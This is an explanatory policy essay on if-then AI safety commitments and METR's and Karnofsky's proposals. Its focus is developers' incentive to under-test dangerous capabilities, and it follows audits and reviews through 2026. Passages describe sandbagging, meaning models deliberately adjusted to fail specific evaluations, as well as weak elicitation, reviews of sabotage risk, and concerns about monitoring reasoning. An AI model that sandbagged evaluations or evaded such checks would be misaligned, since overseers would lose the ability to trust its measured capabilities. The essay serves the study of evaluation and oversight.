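# Holden Karnofsky and METR's case that if-then safety commitments can work despite the incentive to under-test

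## What if-then commitments are, and why they may discourage testing

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a model has dangerous capability X, the developer will hold back release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The idea took shape in 2023, and by mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published versions. Its weak point is that developers usually run the tests for capability X themselves, and finding that capability can cost them a lot of money.

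METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It was called ARC Evals until it announced its new name in December 2023. In September 2023, it urged developers to adopt responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things: the limits, the protections, the evaluation procedures, the response if a model passes a limit, and a way for outsiders to check whether the developer keeps its word. Anthropic calls its own policy the "Responsible Scaling Policy."

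METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 to define RSPs and argue for them publicly. In September 2024 he presented the framework to a wider audience in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He called it "if-then commitments", a term he credits to another paper. He later joined Anthropic, and in 2026 he wrote about the pressure he felt there.

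### One commitment in detail

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the "then" part of a commitment a tripwire capability (companies often say "capability threshold"). In his main example, it is the ability to advise an attacker so well that the attacker has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The paper's notes roughly define the attacker as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. They define a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent.

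If a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined attacker from getting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even store it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological misuse and theft of the weights.

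Many commitments also contain a safety buffer, so the safeguards take effect when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests each time effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model could not cross the whole buffer between two tests. An escape clause, by contrast, lets a developer set the commitment aside if rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards. METR's version still required the developer to test rigorously and to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

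### What a capability evaluation can show

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if somebody tried to make it. For the weapons tripwire, the ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could come closer with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive. In 2024 most companies relied on much simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

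Those questions are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer them would probably make a poor weapons adviser, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much less conclusive, because a model could know the textbook answers and still be useless to a novice whose experiment has gone wrong.

Even a low score is reliable only if testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) and tools. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed with that help. METR (2024) points out that the users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches of their own, and that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Testers can therefore confirm a capability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it doesn't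 rule it out.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that misuse tests work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that evaluators lose most of that advantage once the weights leak or the developer publishes them. It also considers it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to draw out models' full capabilities.

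Anthropic had a mild case of this problem with Claude 3 in early 2024. Opus, the largest model in the family, did worse on some experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic wrote in the model card that it "may have under-elicited the model's capabilities". Opus also scored below its predecessor on two of four general science and medicine question sets. Anthropic still concluded that Claude 3 had not crossed its thresholds. The case shows that a developer can have to make a decision while suspecting that its model's scores are too low. It is hardly evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic volunteered the problem.

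### Three ways to test too little

The under-testing incentive is the incentive developers have to test too little, use weak tests or read unclear results as safe, because finding a tripwire capability would be a burden to them.

The crudest way to avoid triggering a commitment is to run fewer tests. A company can skip an expensive laboratory study, or schedule the evaluation so close to launch that it has no time to follow up a strange result. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes developers who design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. Light testing can also be sensible. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes that if a model is far from a dangerous capability, a full set of high-quality tests may not be worth running, and a score near zero may reveal little.

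Weak elicitation is harder for outsiders to detect. A developer can run every test on its list and report every score truthfully, yet still get a reassuring result because its testers had a week instead of two months or never received a fine-tuned version of the model. METR also considers the possibility that a developer could deliberately adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. Serious elicitation makes this harder, which is one reason METR asks for it.

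Somebody then has to interpret the results. Once its models do well on the easy tests, a developer can enter a grey zone where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A company with a launch date has a reason to treat a failure to show danger as proof that there is none. The 2025 critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of something close to this. It says that their models' results often looked strong, especially on biological and cyber threats, and that the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety. It also says that the companies under-elicited their models' capabilities and shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly. This limits the charge too, because outsiders who cannot measure the under-elicitation cannot tell whether money was the cause.

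### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and neither METR nor Karnofsky proposed them. A developer must choose between two ways of testing a new model.

- Thorough testing costs c = $10 million. It finds the tripwire capability with probability p = 0.3, and a finding causes a delay that costs D = $1 billion.
- Light testing costs nothing and finds nothing. With probability q = 0.1 somebody exposes it, and the developer pays a penalty F = $500 million, in fines, lost customers or both.

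Thorough testing has an expected cost of c + pD, which is $10 million plus 0.3 × $1 billion, or $310 million. Light testing has an expected cost of qF, or $50 million. A developer that cares only about these sums will test thoroughly only if

qF > c + pD

and $50 million is far below $310 million.

Nearly all the expected cost of thorough testing comes from the delay. If the test itself were free, the comparison would still be $300 million against $50 million. With the other numbers fixed, thorough testing would pay off financially only if the delay cost less than about $133 million or the chance of exposure rose above 62 percent. A higher p also makes the right-hand side of the formula bigger, so, perversely, the more a developer suspects its model is dangerous, the stronger its reason not to test it thoroughly.

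The example leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions favour testing. A developer that knows about the risk can fix the problem before an attacker finds it, and avoid a disaster that might destroy the company. Its employees presumably do not want to help anyone build a bioweapon. The delay need not cost $1 billion, since the commitment may require no delay if the safeguards are ready when the developer finds the risk. A light test may only postpone the discovery until after release, when it would cost more. One omission favours avoiding the test, because a rival that takes the lead during a delay may keep it, and the delay could then cost more than $1 billion.

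### Who has raised the objection

Critics made this point online after METR's 2023 proposal. One commenter argued that an internal evaluation team has a conflict of interest, because a dangerous finding could bring delays, public criticism and lost revenue. The commenter added that outside testers might not solve the problem, because a company could choose the most favourable or least experienced ones. A reader commenting on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* argued that such a policy needs a clear threshold for an almost complete stop to AI development, one that nobody can game, and did not see how RSPs helped much with that.

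Some supporters shared the concern. An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy wanted evidence that developers would not sandbag their own evaluations, meaning deliberately get low scores, and suggested a commitment to use an external auditor. METR and Karnofsky's answer to the problem also relied on external verification, in which an independent body checks the developer's tests, results or compliance.

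The objection has since become fairly standard. *Expert Survey* (2025), which polled specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, tells funders that a developer facing regulation may gain by making its model look less capable than it is, and that the major companies may therefore invest too little in uncovering hidden capabilities.

Nearly all of this is reasoning from incentives, and it doesn't show that any company has under-tested. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) comes closer to direct evidence. It found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where bad findings could bring reputational or regulatory trouble. But it studied matters such as privacy, labour and environmental impact, not weapons. It also measured what companies reported, and a company may run a test without publishing the result. Its interviewees also gave more mundane explanations,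 including a shortage of meaningful tests and of people to run them.

### The disclosure problem in economics

Economists have formalized the objection for ordinary products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how much harm, h, their product will cause but can pay k to find out. A firm earns less when buyers expect more harm.

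When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers cannot be sure what a firm's silence means, because some silent firms never tested. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive, because a firm can no longer hide a bad result and because not knowing carries less stigma, since buyers now assume that a silent firm has not tested.

Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h. Under mandatory disclosure, testing is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is its average profit if it tests and discloses the result, minus its profit if it never tests and buyers assume average harm. In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and profit is 100 if buyers know it is safe, 20 if they know it is risky and 50 if they assume average harm. Testing is then worth 60 − 50 = 10. Under voluntary disclosure,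 suppose suspicion of silent firms lowers their profit to 40. A firm that tests earns 100 if the product is safe and 40 if it is risky and the firm stays silent, which averages 70. A firm that does not test earns 40, so testing is worth 30. If the test costs 20, the firm runs it only when it is allowed to withhold a bad result.

That supports the claim about incentives, but it does not show that disclosure duties backfire. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more good news reaches buyers. But the important news about a tripwire capability is bad, and bad news stays hidden when disclosure is voluntary.

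They also observe that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but regulators know too little to do that. American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic. A developer that passes a fixed list of AI evaluations may have left similar gaps in its testing.

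In the basic model, if a firm is liable for all the harm its product does, the disclosure rule makes no difference and the firm has an incentive to learn the risk. This applies only partly to AI catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

Polinsky and Shavell's result also shows a weaker disincentive to test than the worked example does. In their model, mandatory disclosure leads firms to gather less information, but information always keeps some value because a good result raises profits. In the $310 million example, a good result earns the developer nothing, so thorough testing can only cost it money. The results differ because the model assumes that firms can prove their good results, for example by having a reputable independent body attest to them. An AI developer gets that benefit only if customers and governments can tell a thorough test that found nothing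 from a light one.

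## The argument METR and Karnofsky made in 2023 and 2024

METR's 2023 post and Karnofsky's 2024 paper both address the broad question of how anyone can trust a company's assessment of its own models, but neither explicitly mentions the incentive to under-test. Karnofsky comes closest when he asks how to ensure that developers run their evaluations correctly and interpret the results reasonably, and when he warns that voluntary commitments won't stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities. Readers can piece together an answer to the incentive from proposals that also served other purposes.

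### METR's five components

On limits, METR asked each developer to name the observations that would show further scaling is unsafe, or "strongly might be". A developer that took the second phrase seriously could not count an unclear result as a pass. On protections, the developer had to work out which safeguards it needed to contain catastrophic risks. One of METR's examples was autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A developer that found this ability in a model before its security was ready might have to confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause further development.

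METR wanted evaluation procedures that would catch early warning signs promptly. Its post has little technical detail, but the first version of Anthropic's policy, published a week earlier with substantial advice from METR's staff, has much more (Anthropic, 2023). To test whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic planned to set it tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because someone could probably improve a model that succeeded 10 percent of the time. Passing half the tasks would count as a warning sign. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of computing, and a person would read the transcripts to find out why the model had failed.

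Rules like these leave less room for weak elicitation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated a well over 90 percent chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Beth Barnes of METR basically agreed, but added that the elicitation rules her team had helped draft were important to that judgement.

METR's question about response was whether the developer was prepared to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly. Under Anthropic's procedure, if an alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided the test was too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Some such procedure is necessary because tests do raise false alarms, but it lets the company that would lose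 from a delay decide whether the alarm was false.

Another of Anthropic's rules, by contrast, discourages light testing. If Anthropic learned that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the tests, it would stop deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Light testing could therefore lose Anthropic sales, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

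Accountability was METR's last component and the one closest to the under-testing problem. METR asked how outsiders could verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, how they could criticise the policy, and how the developer would avoid changing it in a rushed or opaque way. The last question matters because a developer that can quietly rewrite its tests has no need to skip them. Anthropic's answer was to publish changes and require its board to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Christiano thought this much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight. METR required developers to explain how their commitments would be verified, but did not insist on an outside auditor.

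### Practice for stricter rules

METR expected audits to come later. It hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while developers solved the practical problems of running the tests. Regulators could eventually adopt the procedures that had worked and hire the people who had run them. METR thought the final system should include industry standards, third-party audits, national regulation and some form of international enforcement.

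The outside checks therefore come towards the end. The incentive to under-test is least constrained during the practice period, when the developer largely checks itself.

METR also admitted that, because the science was very new, it could not promise tests that would reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. Even an honest developer can get a clean result if the test misses the danger, and repeated false alarms give a reluctant developer a respectable reason to ignore the warnings. Open Philanthropy later concluded that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected, and that outside evaluators already had trouble getting enough access.

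METR edited the post on 26 October 2023. It had originally opened the post by calling RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of AI catastrophes. In the new opening, METR still argued that widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with business as usual, but added that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". METR explained in a footnote that some readers had worried it would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

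The original already mentioned standards, audits and regulation, so METR did not add that part of the argument to satisfy its critics. A smaller edit, more relevant to testing, removed the assumption that a developer with an RSP will find the danger. METR first wrote that adopting an RSP should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling has become too dangerous. It changed this to say that adoption should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer is to identify that point.

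The next day, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause. He supported RSPs partly because people who thought the risks small or distant could accept them too. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

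### The escape clause

A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. METR therefore allowed a developer to keep scaling if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to work with governments on limits for everyone, including itself. In METR's sample wording, the developer calls this "a dire situation" and accepts accountability for the decision to proceed.

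Other versions of the clause set different thresholds. Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Karnofsky's short example in 2024 was much easier to invoke, since it applied whenever a developer without such commitments came close to building a more capable model. He referred readers to METR's more detailed wording, and he wrote about the subject again in 2026. OpenAI's later clause, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment.

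Akash Wasil, who criticized how supporters were presenting RSPs, objected that such clauses let companies break their promises when they fear losing the race to a less cautious competitor. Wasil still thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might have to break its promises, and believed only governments could solve the problem.

The clause should make a developer more willing to test, because the developer knows that a bad result may not require it to stop while its rivals overtake it. But the clause does this by weakening the promise to stop, and it also gives the developer a new reason not to look. A developer that finds the capability and carries on must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is unsafe, and it can avoid that announcement by never finding the capability. METR's demand for rigorous testing is supposed to prevent this, but during the voluntary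 period the developer decides what counts as rigorous.

### Karnofsky's checks inside the company

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, published a year after METR's post, goes into more detail about tests. The simple tests that most companies were using are easier than the real task, so a model's failure on them is evidence that it is safe. If the model passes, the developer loses its main argument that the model is safe, and it doesn't need proof of danger before taking precautions.

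Easy tests work while models are weak, but Karnofsky (2024) warned in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that they would stop providing either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved. He proposed backing them up with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. A model could pass and still lack the tripwire capability in the real world, but no practical test would remain that could show this. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability, and act accordingly.

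That is a good rule for the grey zone because it stops a company from treating uncertainty as permission to launch. But a limit eval is a slow, expensive test that a reluctant developer would rather avoid, and Karnofsky left enforcement out of that paper.

Karnofsky proposed addressing weak elicitation by using highly experienced researchers and giving them enough time and resources. Some of the company promises he cited were firmer than others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out plans to test versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, and to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic wanted its testers to use methods close to its own best. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "working to equip" its evaluators with state-of-the-art techniques.

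Safety buffers allow for some error in the timing of tests. Suppose, using Anthropic's figures, that a test triggers an alarm once a model reaches effective compute C, the real danger begins at 6C, and models are tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model is just below C at one test and just below 4C at the next. Its effective compute could then still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the danger begins.

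Weak elicitation can use up that margin. If poor testing delays the alarm until the model reaches 1.5C, the next test could come at almost 6C, and a longer delay could carry the model past the danger point even if the developer kept to the fourfold schedule. Anthropic also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, but those would have the same weakness if the elicitation was poor.

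The company's own people might notice if it under-tested. OpenAI promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and, with some redactions, to staff. Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with its board and trust. It also assigned one employee to report to them every quarter on any failures to carry out the policy, and planned to have an anonymous way to report non-compliance by the time it reached ASL-3. Karnofsky reasoned that more people would see the decisions, so somebody would be more likely to spot a breach. An engineer who knows that the testers had a week instead of two months can tell the board, although the board also has to consider what a delay would cost.

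### The promised audits and the timetable

Karnofsky cited audit promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, but both were weaker than the argument needs. OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. But the audits would happen as often as its internal Safety Advisory Group decided, or when its leadership or board requested them. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an online commentary on the policy, quoted this promise and asked for a stronger commitment to outside testing.

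Anthropic promised even less, mentioning external audits only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, so the promise did not cover the ASL-3 tests for bioweapons. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section on external review.) Auditors also had no established method to follow. Christiano wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet worked out audits that would give outsiders confidence in Anthropic's security.

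Karnofsky did not treat these promises as sufficient. He wrote that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified external auditors emerging and on regulation backing the commitments. He then gave an example of how events might unfold from September 2024:

- For one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments, while the early adopters learned which procedures worked.
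- Starting in one to two years, formal industry standards and third-party audits would receive more emphasis.
- From about two years on, if the practices had matured enough, policymakers could write regulations based on them.

Karnofsky described this path as possible but did not forecast it. He thought it was too early in 2024 for governments to prescribe particular commitments, though they could encourage companies to make them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he later suggested that a law could require third-party audits and leave the details to companies. He compared early commitments to the first version of a software product, released quickly and then improved. He also noted that companies had published few revisions so far. Anthropic had revised its policy, and many of the changes made it more flexible. Added flexibility can let a company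 drop inconvenient tests as well as pointless ones, so the number of revisions is weak evidence of whether testing has improved.

Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and said AI developers "should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". He expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers and make universal compliance less likely. Incomplete enforcement could then punish the responsible developers. He also doubted that anyone could ever completely rule out a tripwire capability.

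### What each check does to the incentive

In the earlier example, a developer that cares only about money tests thoroughly if qF > c + pD. Here q is the chance that somebody exposes a light test, F is the penalty, c is the cost of thorough testing, p is the chance that it finds the tripwire capability, and D is the cost of the resulting delay. The break-even q is the chance of exposure above which thorough testing pays. The figures are still illustrative.

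| Change to the example | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| No change (F = $500 million, D = $1 billion, p = 0.3) | 62% |
| D falls to $500 million | 32% |
| F rises to $1 billion | 31% |
| D falls to $500 million and F rises to $1 billion | 16% |
| Better elicitation raises p to 0.5, with F and D unchanged | 102% |

Audits work by raising q, which was only 10 percent in the example. To change the developer's decision without help from the law, they would have to raise it above 62 percent. Occasional audits would not be enough. If auditors examined half of all models and never missed a weak test, and weak tests of the other half still had a 10 percent chance of exposure, q would be 55 percent. An audit must also have consequences. If the auditor reports privately to the company and nobody else finds out, the developer may face no penalty.

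Standards raise q in a different way, by making it easier to prove that a test was weak. Without a standard, a company can defend a week of elicitation as a reasonable judgement, but if a standard requires two months, a week is a breach. The drawback, which Polinsky and Shavell also found with bicycles and mattresses, is that a company can meet every written requirement and not test anything the requirements leave out.

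Law can raise F through fines or liability. It can also lower D if it binds rivals, because part of the cost of a delay is the business that competitors take. Halving D lowers the break-even q from 62 to 32 percent, about as much as doubling the penalty does. But a law that covers rivals does not necessarily delay them. A competitor can still launch if its safeguards are ready or its model lacks the capability, and the developer loses revenue during the delay whatever its rivals do. With D halved and the penalty doubled, the break-even q is 16 percent, so the original 10 percent chance of exposure would still be too low.

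The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the measures a developer can take alone. Better elicitation makes a thorough test more likely to find the capability, and so raises the expected cost of testing. At a p of 0.5, thorough testing would not pay even if exposure were certain. A safety buffer has a similar effect because it triggers safeguards earlier, although the early warning may also shorten the delay. If p were 0.5 but early preparation cut D to $400 million, the break-even q would be 42 percent.

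A developer can improve its elicitation, add a buffer, inform its board and hire an auditor on its own. It needs others to help create a supply of qualified auditors, agree on a standard for adequate tests, and pass laws that bind its rivals. These outside checks do the most to change the incentive to under-test, but a developer that wants to avoid an unfavorable finding has little reason to hurry them.

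METR and Karnofsky's case for starting with voluntary commitments is stronger if dangerous capabilities are still some way off. With the example's original penalty and delay, a developer that is almost sure its model is harmless, with p below 4 percent, does better to test thoroughly even if the chance of exposure is only 10 percent. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models did not seem close to the tripwires people had proposed, so the voluntary period might have been fairly safe. But the auditors, standards and laws would have to be in place before p rose much. Karnofsky wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities appeared within the next few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be well enough developed to contain them.

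## Whether auditors, standards and laws arrived by the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, outside evaluators could see far more inside AI companies than they could when Karnofsky published his Carnegie paper. The companies still chose whether to give them access and could keep evidence from the public. There was a voluntary standard for reporting tests. Laws came sooner than Karnofsky had suggested, and the American ones mostly hold developers to policies they write themselves.

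### Outside testing before 2026

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some people thought it was auditing the companies. In 2024 METR explained that it had audited neither model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to publish its findings, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the launch. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Even an evaluator with no stake in the launch can get a falsely reassuring result under those conditions.

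In late 2024 an Anthropic employee and a METR staff member disagreed online about what was limiting audits. The Anthropic employee knew of no outside organisation that could carry out a strong audit, and pointed out that Anthropic was funding new evaluators. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR better access before a launch and let it publish what it found. The METR staff member admitted that METR was short-staffed and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer, but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The staff member also suggested some less demanding steps, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its procedures.

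Access improved in 2025. Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, that is, of secretly undermining the people relying on them. METR read the unredacted report, sent written questions, interviewed employees and asked for specific assurances about the models. Anthropic told METR how much effective compute had grown between models, because its argument rested partly on the new models not being a big jump from the old ones. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, and its questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

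METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument, though, rather than building its own. It had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and it acknowledged that the process would not work against a developer trying to game it. Such a review can catch a careless argument, but it is much less likely to catch a developer that deliberately tested lightly and described the tests as thorough.

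### What twelve companies had promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 0 percent for a criterion the policy did not mention to 100 percent for one it addressed in an exemplary way. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent.

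Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 51 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting provisions their peers had already written.

Independent oversight was one of the weak areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 percent. Scores for external audit were somewhat better. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for promising annual outside audits of its compliance, although the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy. Anthropic scored 75 percent for a roughly annual outside review, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its judgements about risk were right. No company scored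 above 50 percent on letting outsiders repeat its capability tests, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Scores varied more for elicitation, where companies were graded on explaining how their testers would match the efforts of realistic attackers. OpenAI got 90 percent, Anthropic and Microsoft each got 75 percent, and five companies got zero.

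These scores rate written policies, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or badly because its policy is short, even if its private habits are good. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. They also found that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from its draft policy before finalizing it, and that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft thresholds. A developer that can delete an inconvenient threshold does not need to under-test, but xAI's reason for the change is not public, so it may or may not have removed the thresholds because they were inconvenient.

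### How much assurance an audit can give

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a company's report to searching its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these kinds of audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

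The paper placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1. It recommended that the most advanced developers aim in the near term for level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This is a serious problem for METR and Karnofsky's case, because a company with an incentive to under-test also has a motive to mislead its auditor, and only level 4 is designed to rule out serious deception. Lower levels still help against a company that cuts corners but would not lie about it, which may well be the more common case.

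Brundage and colleagues also wanted standard contract terms so that companies could not shop around for friendly auditors, a worry that critics had raised about METR's original proposal. They called for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

### When Anthropic must accept a reviewer

Anthropic's policy made external review compulsory in 2026, but only in a narrow case. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if two conditions hold:

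- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research.
- Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge whether its conclusions were right.

A model reaches the first threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also reaches this threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The ability to help with a biological weapon, Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire capability, does not make a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review when one is not compulsory.

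The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They see everything in the report except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons. They can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

The rule for when a review is required is weaker than the terms of the review itself. Anthropic decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, so the review meant to check its judgement becomes compulsory only after Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed it. A company that under-tested for this capability could also avoid the duty to bring in a reviewer. Anthropic has invited reviews that may not have been required, so the gap matters less as long as it keeps doing so.

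### METR moves in

Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how much the model could speed up AI research. It worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Later that month METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, again within ten business days, and said it was not trying to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic did not pay for either assessment, but it could edit both summaries before METR signed off.

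Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replied that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

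Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the METR team had started. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. This arrangement was close to what METR's representative had suggested in 2024, and it supports the view that companies' unwillingness had been a large part of the bottleneck.

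The new terms were a real change. A few days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had begun under the old terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

METR published its first results from the deeper access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside verification is supposed to produce this kind of disagreement, where someone else reads the same ambiguous evidence and publishes a different view.

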